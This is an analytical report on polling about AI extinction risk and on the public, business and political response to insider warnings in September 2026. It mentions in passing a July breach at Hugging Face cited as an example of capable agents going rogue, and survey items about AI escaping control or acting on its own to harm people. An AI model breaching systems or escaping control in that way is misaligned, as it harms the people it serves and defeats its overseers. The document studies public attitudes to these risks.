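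The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can be concerned about an event, or think fear of it is justified, without expecting it to happen.

Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll for the online magazine The Argument in which 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. This is about half the figure in the Yahoo/YouGov poll seven months earlier. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society, whereas extinction means that everybody dies. The Argument also polled registered voters rather than all adults.

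Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving each version of a question to a random half of the sample. Yahoo/YouGov did this in the same October survey when it asked whether people approved of demolishing the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom. One half first read a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Disapproval was 59 per cent in that half and 57 per cent in the other, so the quotation made almost no difference, probably because people already had firm views about the ballroom. A similar test on extinction would show whether the gap between 53 and 27 per cent comes from the wording.

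News reports also cover several earlier polls. In April 2023, YouGov asked a very large sample about the end of the human race, and in May, Reuters and Ipsos asked about risks to humanity. In July, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the result. The last row of the table shows the Russian survey that Komsomolskaya Pravda reported.

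| Poll | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% yes |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | 70% agreed |
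| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
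| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Russian Field, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Whether fears that AI could slip out of human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified |

A journalist could show almost any trend by comparing only two rows. Comparing the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 61 per cent with Politico's 63 per cent, for example, would make it look as if opinion had hardly changed in more than three years.

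### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare, according to Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics. But YouGov has repeated its question about AI and human extinction in the same words, so its results can show a trend. Concern fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent among 1,110 adults in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. That drop is too large to be sampling error. YouGov's June 2025 poll of 1,112 adults found that concern had risen again since March.

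The first of these results may have been unusually high. The poll was taken within weeks of the open letter of March 2023, and the extinction question was the last of three, so respondents may have been more inclined to worry about AI after answering two questions about it.

In a later survey, YouGov asked almost the same question but replaced "AI" with "a technology", and 41 per cent were concerned. Because the wording changed, this result doesn't belong in the series. It is still odd that the figure is lower than the 46 per cent for AI in 2023. AI is a technology, and so are nuclear weapons, so at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI alone. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but it's also possible that many people were reacting to the word "AI".

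Answers to broader questions have followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, as chatbots became widely known. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it was still about half in August 2026. Nearly all the growth in concern since 2021 therefore came in a few months of 2023, well before the insiders' warnings of September 2026.

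People could easily mistake Quinnipiac's results from two different questions for a trend. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80 per cent were concerned about AI in general. Anyone who compared that with the 73 per cent in September might think that Americans had calmed down.

### How people rank it against other worries

Most polls about extinction from AI don't measure how important voters consider the issue, but Jain's did. Only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. 27 per cent thought AI was likely to end humanity, and 25 of every 27 of them left it off the list.

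Some of these voters may think that nothing can stop an AI takeover, or that it will come long after their deaths. Others may have given the answer without thinking about what it would mean.

When people compare several dangers, they rank AI well below nuclear war and climate change. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 adults a list of 11 possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 55 per cent, followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Robots or AI came fifth with 16 per cent, one point ahead of a volcano or tsunami. Two months later, 53 per cent told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Unless opinion changed a great deal in between, more than a third of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but wouldn't have put it among the three most likely causes of extinction.

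Chapman University's annual survey asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, gives the results for April 2026, when 1,221 adults took part:

- Corrupt government officials came first, with 61.1 per cent afraid or very afraid.
- US involvement in a new world war came second, with 58 per cent.
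- AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9 per cent.
- AI harming the economy came seventh, with 49.7 per cent.

According to the report's headline, AI entered the top ten for the first time. But the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so the survey can't show whether these fears had grown. Neither fear is about a takeover. Someone who worries about AI in politics may be thinking of fake videos of candidates. People who never used AI tools were more likely to fear AI's effect on politics (55 per cent) than weekly users (46 per cent), though this doesn't prove that using AI reduces fear.

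Open-ended questions are an even harder test. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In the years before the 2026 warnings, the category closest to AI, the advance of computers and technology, usually got 1 per cent or less.

When the subject is AI itself, many people worry more about other people than about machines. The September Quinnipiac poll found a split of 52 to 33 per cent, but respondents had to choose one, which can hide people who worry about both. In the same month, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Everyday harms worry people even more. In a Fox News poll of voters in April 2026, the leading worries were privacy and jobs, which 63 and 56 per cent thought AI was hurting. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about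 misinformation and 83 per cent about personal privacy, twice the share who were concerned about the end of the human race.

Many people also think AI will mostly affect somebody else. In a spring 2026 survey of 1,099 adults (YouGov, 2026), 46 per cent expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28 per cent expected them in their own lives. The gap was wider for the size of the effect, with 61 per cent expecting AI to affect society a lot and 19 per cent expecting it to affect their own lives a lot. A takeover would affect the respondents too, so most of them can't have had one in mind. Warning researchers would say they had not personalised the danger. When YouGov asked the same people to choose words for their feelings about AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 23 per cent chose "scared".

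### How opinion differs between countries

Like Americans, Russians are more worried than not. In the November 2026 survey, 18 per cent thought fears of losing control of AI were definitely justified and 41 per cent rather justified, while 31 per cent called them exaggerated and 10 per cent couldn't say. Komsomolskaya Pravda's article says that "more than 60 per cent" thought the fears justified, but its figures add up to 59, and rounding can't explain the difference. Among people over 60, 68 per cent thought the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30.

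In the United States, young people seem to worry more. When YouGov gave Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction, 21 per cent of those under 30 chose robots or AI, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The Russian and American surveys used such different questions that comparing them may reveal little about the two countries. Older Russians who considered a fear justified may not have been thinking of machines killing everyone.

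British polling has mostly concerned what the government should do. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superhuman AI. Three-quarters wanted the law to prohibit AI systems that can escape their environments, and 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, according to Time. ControlAI chose the questions, and respondents could easily support a ban because it required no sacrifice from them.

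*Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Noetel and Graham, 2024) reports that about eight in ten people in Australia thought preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is close to the 70 per cent of American voters who agreed with a similar statement in 2023.

People in much of Asia are more hopeful about AI than Americans. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea, with Britain in between. In Ipsos polling used by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The people Ipsos surveys online in countries such as China and Indonesia are, by its own account,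 more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and they are also the people most likely to gain from AI.

Being hopeful about AI products also doesn't mean someone thinks a takeover is impossible. An Indonesian shopkeeper may love her translation app and still think that a much more powerful system could escape control, but few surveys have asked people like her about this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28 per cent covered the United States, while no other country reached 10 per cent. Almost none of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Confident claims about how the world sees an AI takeover therefore depend mostly on polls of Americans.

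### What happens when people hear the argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, some its immediate effects on society, such as biased decisions, and some its benefits.

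People who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but stayed just as worried as before about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, which matches the polls.

This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete within one person's mind, at least for a few minutes. But a rating scale lets someone rate every danger highly. Research on the pandemic suggested that people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry, and the experiments didn't test what people would read about or campaign on afterwards. Newspapers and parliamentary committees also have limited space and time, so critics who say that extinction talk distracts editors and politicians could still be right.

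Kestin and Soares studied a much longer and more demanding message. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

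The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median (the middle answer when all are put in order) rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but it is a poorer guide to how much opinion changed. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 per cent, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimate and one lowered it, and the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument less convincing, but the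 pattern among the others is consistent with newcomers not yet having formed a view.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The event had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly wanted them to. That speaker, Soares, also co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent, though that question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. Nobody asked the Harvard audience again a month later, when many of those who had raised their answers may have lowered them again.

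Confidence rose too, most among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with one articulate speaker makes a hard question seem easier than it is.

There is little evidence beyond these two studies. About one in eight of the studies Biały and colleagues reviewed used a survey experiment, and hardly any dealt with AI as powerful as a takeover would require. The Harvard event and the headline experiments measured beliefs and worry, so they can't show whether a warning gets anyone to write to a politician. Research on fear appeals suggests this would depend on whether the message offered something worth doing.

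### How firm these opinions are

Some people agree with a statement because agreeing is easier than arguing, a tendency survey researchers call *acquiescence*, or agreement bias. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked one random group whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60 per cent agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57 per cent agreed.

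University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults. Of these, 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both. That is a sensible position, since a technology can do both, but some of those people were probably just agreeing with whatever statement they were given.

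In September 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress used a leading question in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asking whether AI could soon be used dangerously and giving weapons development and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. To say no, a person would have to believe that nobody could use AI for any such purpose. The result therefore shows little except that most people can imagine a misuse of AI once someone has described it.

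Of the questions about extinction, the one on whether preventing it should be a global priority is the most prone to agreement bias, because people had to agree or disagree with a statement that also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls should be less prone to this bias because they let people choose a degree of risk or concern.

People also give opinions on subjects they have never considered. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave a view. AI, by contrast, is well known. In the spring of 2026, 78 per cent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). But in YouGov's August 2025 survey, 40 per cent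 said they understood the issues surrounding it not very well or not at all.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain the worry, though. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. Those who claimed this knowledge may have overstated it, but they had at least taken an interest.

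The most extreme survey answers need the most caution. If 17 per cent of American adults really thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", that would be more than 40 million people, and one would expect many of them to be protesting. Some probably meant only that AI is dangerous, and others may not have read the question carefully. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, 2024) reports that 12 per cent of adults under 30 in one opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. People who click through a survey for a small reward can add several percentage points to any alarming answer.

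The lower figures are harder to dismiss. Even when people had to choose among 11 causes of extinction, about one in six chose AI, five times as many as chose zombies. Politico's poll also found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

Shallow opinions can also change fast when a danger stops being theoretical. Jain compares AI with abortion in American politics. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt the Republicans. That became clear only after the Supreme Court ended the right. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the AI poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way.

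## The September 2026 warnings and what the public did

In September 2026, a forecast of an AI takeover led the news in several countries for about a week. No AI crisis occurred, but this was the closest thing yet to a real test of how the public responds to such a forecast. Pollsters happened to be running surveys both before and after it.

### From a post on X to the White House

OpenAI later described the July breach at Hugging Face as a warning about increasingly capable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Soon after the breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

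On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. *The Wall Street Journal* published his warning the same day, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by the next morning Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. On Wednesday *Newsnight* put Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent to Geoffrey Hinton, and CBS News then ran an extended interview with Coxon.

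On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". President Trump dismissed the idea, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Fortune, he opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage.

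### Why this warning spread

Coxon's claim was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements about safety since 2023, most of them by more senior people. The table compares four of them with Coxon's post.

| Warning | Who gave it | What they claimed | Public opposition to data centres | Views on X |
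|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | A 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe | Not yet a political issue | – |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Barely measured | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Becoming a majority | About 1 million in 48 hours |
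| July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees of rival companies | Government should help to pace AI development | A majority | – |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | A majority | Over 100 million within days |

All of these warnings came from insiders, so having worked at an AI company can't explain why Coxon's post did so much better than Leike's. A stated probability can't explain it either, since Hinton gave one in 2023 and Coxon's post contained a deadline but no probability. Hubinger's figure probably helped the story move from X to television, because interviewers could turn it into a question anyone could understand.

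The breach at Hugging Face is a better candidate. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argues that it gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Sceptics could still ask for such an example when Leike resigned. But the employees' letter of July had much less effect, even though it had many more signatures and came out when the breach was much fresher.

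Agreement between rivals also looks like a weaker cause of the public reaction because the chief executives' endorsements came four days after Coxon's post. That was too late to have started the reaction, though the endorsements may have kept the story in the news. Earlier support from two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, may have mattered more. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Companies can usually portray someone who resigns as disgruntled, but this is difficult when the people still doing the work say he is right.

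Many Americans also disliked AI before September, for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg reports that opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By the time Coxon posted, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity prices, and Gallup found more opposition to a local data centre than to a local nuclear plant. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that the share of workers who feared technology would make their jobs obsolete had risen by seven points in a year to 27 per cent. In June only 9 per cent of Americans told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI, the lowest share since Pew began asking in 2021, according to techtrenches.dev's *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them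 Use It*.

People who already resent an industry are easily persuaded that it is reckless. But dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because it was about as strong in July, when the employees published their letter.

The letter therefore had a recent incident, insiders, agreement among rivals and public hostility to AI behind it, but it did not spread as Coxon's post did. Coxon was one man with a personal story, having given up his Anthropic shares, and a television producer could book him for an interview far more easily than the letter's 1,100 signatories. He also wrote that AI could kill everyone, whereas the letter asked the government to support tools for pacing development.

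Luck may explain the rest of the post's reach. Lichtenberg draws on the *availability cascade*, a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. When ten friends mention a warning to a woman in one day, she may feel that she has ten reasons to worry, but if all ten saw the same post, she has only one. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can start because an influential account happened to share a post at a busy hour. On this view, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, and a nearly identical post on another day might have gone unnoticed.

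The five warnings differ in too many ways to separate the effects of these causes. Most plausibly, the breach and the existing dislike of AI made the audience receptive, a blunt sentence and a colleague's confirmation started the story spreading, and chance determined how far it spread.

### What people did in the first week

The widely quoted view counts for Coxon's post are mostly consistent. In articles of 10 September, Lichtenberg gives more than 100 million and Forlini more than 150 million, while Axios counted 142 million at about the same time. A report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which the Hindustan Times also carried, mentions hundreds of millions, but that includes a colleague's post. Lichtenberg at one point writes of "over 100 million accounts", which mistakes views for people. On any of these figures, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's.

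In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that figure would be a large audience for a dispute about AI safety.

Some people looked for more information or donated money. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the article. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually did in a week. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior and is funded mostly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

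All three figures come from the Journal's report, and each needs some caution. Soares and Palisade's director had been giving such warnings themselves and welcomed the attention. A tenfold rise could still mean a small number of people if few had read the article before. But Wikipedia counts its readers automatically, and its figure is consistent with the other two.

The Journal's reporters wrote that "panic" about AI spread across mainstream America that week, but nobody in their article had left home, hoarded food or attacked anyone. Two parents at a school hockey game in New Jersey asked Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had introduced bills on AI oversight, what was going on. Members of a Bible study group in Miami put questions to their minister, who had written a book on AI for church leaders. A mental health counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats to persuade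 her friends to use AI less. Some agreed, and others, she said, thought she was "the weird friend". A software executive's teenage children wondered over dinner whether the "Matrix world" was imminent.

This resembles the milling researchers have seen after flood warnings. People took the forecast to whoever they thought would know, such as a politician, a minister or a friend in the business. One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, asked her group chat for "thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". People warned of a flood are usually told what to do. Forlini had no advice to give her friend, and she criticises Coxon for not offering any, since he mainly urged fellow researchers to speak up. People on social media suggested calling a legislator.

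The clearest changes in behavior came from businesses, which had precautions they could take. Erez Kaminski's company Ketryx sells software to makers of medical devices, and about half the customers he spoke to that week raised worries about AI. At a dinner that Thursday, his staff decided to review all their risk-management systems. An executive at Quest Software, a security company, said that customers who had assumed they wouldn't be hacked had begun preparing for it. These precautions are better suited to events like the Hugging Face breach than to human extinction. But an investor who coaches technology founders spoke to about a dozen chief executives that evening, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

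There is little evidence on whether people stopped using AI, as one would expect many to do if they were acutely afraid of it. In May, before the warnings, 52 per cent of American workers told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 15 per cent used it daily, up from 4 per cent in 2023. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 21 per cent of adults told the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, that they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue or planned to. That is surprisingly many for a month in which AI's makers were arguing over whether it would lead to extinction. Neither poll can show whether usage fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

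Investors didn't expect customers to leave. On 18 November Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock market debut in history, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The valuation fell to about $1.3 trillion by the close of the first day of trading.

People could keep using chatbots and still follow Coxon's advice. He told the news agency AFP in November that ordinary users should continue because the technology was useful, but should know that chatbots were not its final form (Boursorama, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés*, 2026).

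### Whether opinion moved

Two pollsters asked the same questions before and after Coxon's post, and the answers hardly changed. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was up 11 points since April 2025. At the end of September 2026 it was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Opinion had shifted much more in the year to March, when there were few extinction headlines, than it did in September, when they were everywhere.

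Reuters/Ipsos found a slight move the other way. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. That is larger than the 3-point rise, so opinion may not have changed.

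The two polls also covered different topics from the warning. Someone convinced by Coxon that AI may kill everyone in 2030 can still expect it to be helpful in daily life until then, and may tell Quinnipiac so. Both polls came at least a week after the post, so they would have missed a spike of worry that lasted a few days.

Still, the pattern resembles the response to *The Day After* in 1983, which got people thinking but changed few opinions. Most Americans already had an opinion about AI companies by September 2026, and Coxon confirmed it.

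Support for slowing down was high at the end of September, but the level varied by question. There were no earlier versions of these questions to compare them with.

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent thought they should slow down, which makes 77 per cent.
- In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.
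- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing.

The remaining 32 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, which probably explains much of the gap between 55 and 77 per cent. Many people say they don't know when a poll makes that easy. Among those with a view, about four in five wanted to slow down.

The AP-NORC poll also shows why this support did not readily turn into support for either party. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

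People worried more about everyday costs than about AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults that began on 28 September. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 74 per cent for the price of petrol and energy and 73 per cent for the price of food and consumer goods. Concern about AI was about as widespread as concern about people being unable to find work (48 per cent), which is high for a technology. But Pew asked about AI's role in the economy, so the result is weak evidence of how much people feared a takeover.

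### Protests

The 150 million views did not lead to large protests. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post, about two dozen people gathered in San Francisco for a "Stop the AI Race" rally (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was outside a software conference on a Thursday morning, a poor time to draw a crowd, but more people work on AI in San Francisco than anywhere else.

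Later protests were larger.

| Date (2026) | Place | Main demand | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | More than 300 |
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a software conference | Stop the AI race | About two dozen |
| 14 November | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | A treaty between the United States and China | About 150 |
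| 21 November | London | A pause in advanced AI | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London, to Downing Street | AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion | Hundreds |

Sources disagree about the size of the November march in London, which the campaign group PauseAI organised. Yeni Şafak, which quotes several marchers, reported hundreds of people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000, without explaining where the number comes from. London is the only city that had similar marches before and after September, and even on the higher estimate the crowd only tripled. A crowd of 1,000 equals about one in 9,000 Londoners.

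The November marchers came because of the danger of a takeover. Chris, 33, told a reporter that he knew it sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", but that experts were warning about it. Alastair, 60, expected humanity to lose control. The motives in December were more mixed. Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, helped organise that march, and its demands included limits on data centres because of their environmental effects.

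Stop the AI Race announced rallies in about 20 cities for mid-November, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report based on AFP's. If each had drawn as many people as San Francisco's, the total would have been about 3,000 protesters worldwide. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student who took part, accepted that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but thought that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise. The warnings did not by themselves produce a crowd, but it is too early to conclude that the movement against AI has failed, since the nuclear freeze campaigners spent two years organising before their great march of 1982.

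### Bills, an accord and an election

Politicians reacted faster than the public did. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who usually argues for beating China in AI, called the risks "scary as hell". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

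Laws did not follow as quickly, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. That autumn someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but would also have overridden some state laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it unacceptable, partly because it was much weaker than the steps Amodei's essay had just called for (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that some of the essay's ideas were too new to put into legal language, and that the company would revise the parts about state law.

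On 29 September Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that committed the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify less than a week later before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of safety bills. Representatives of large AI companies were also due to testify. A small group of supporters held up signs outside City Hall.

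Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and anger over data centres helped them in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about data centres to defeat a Republican senator in Ohio, and that Gina Hinojosa did the same to become governor of Texas. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called the results the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

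AI companies and their investors had also spent heavily on elections and often lost. Much of the money went through *super PACs*, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman backed one of these, Leading the Future, which opposed strict regulation. Two committees in or close to its network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

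The election results are weak evidence of what the public thought of the September warnings. Republicans lost all over the country, when only 21 per cent of Americans thought the economy was in good shape and a war with Iran had pushed up energy prices. Public First, a rival group that Anthropic backs and that wants stricter rules, also supported several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Being a Republican seems to have hurt these candidates more than either side's view of AI. Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win, and dozens of them did.

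Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 per cent of voters in exit polls said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question combined two subjects, so a voter furious about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. In an October Gallup poll of 1,057 registered voters, half called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare, and 47 per cent said it of the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

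Voters in many places decided directly on data centres, and they usually chose to restrict them. These were local decisions about land, noise and power. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to changes in zoning rules. The Cato Institute favours light regulation and has reason to play the results down, but its description of what people voted on is useful.

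The movement against data centres was also well under way before September. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer. Residents can oppose a data centre at a council meeting or vote on a ballot measure, and sometimes see the project cancelled, whereas the takeover forecast offers no similar way to act. Some voters frightened by Coxon may have voted against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on their ballot, but none of the polls included a question about this.

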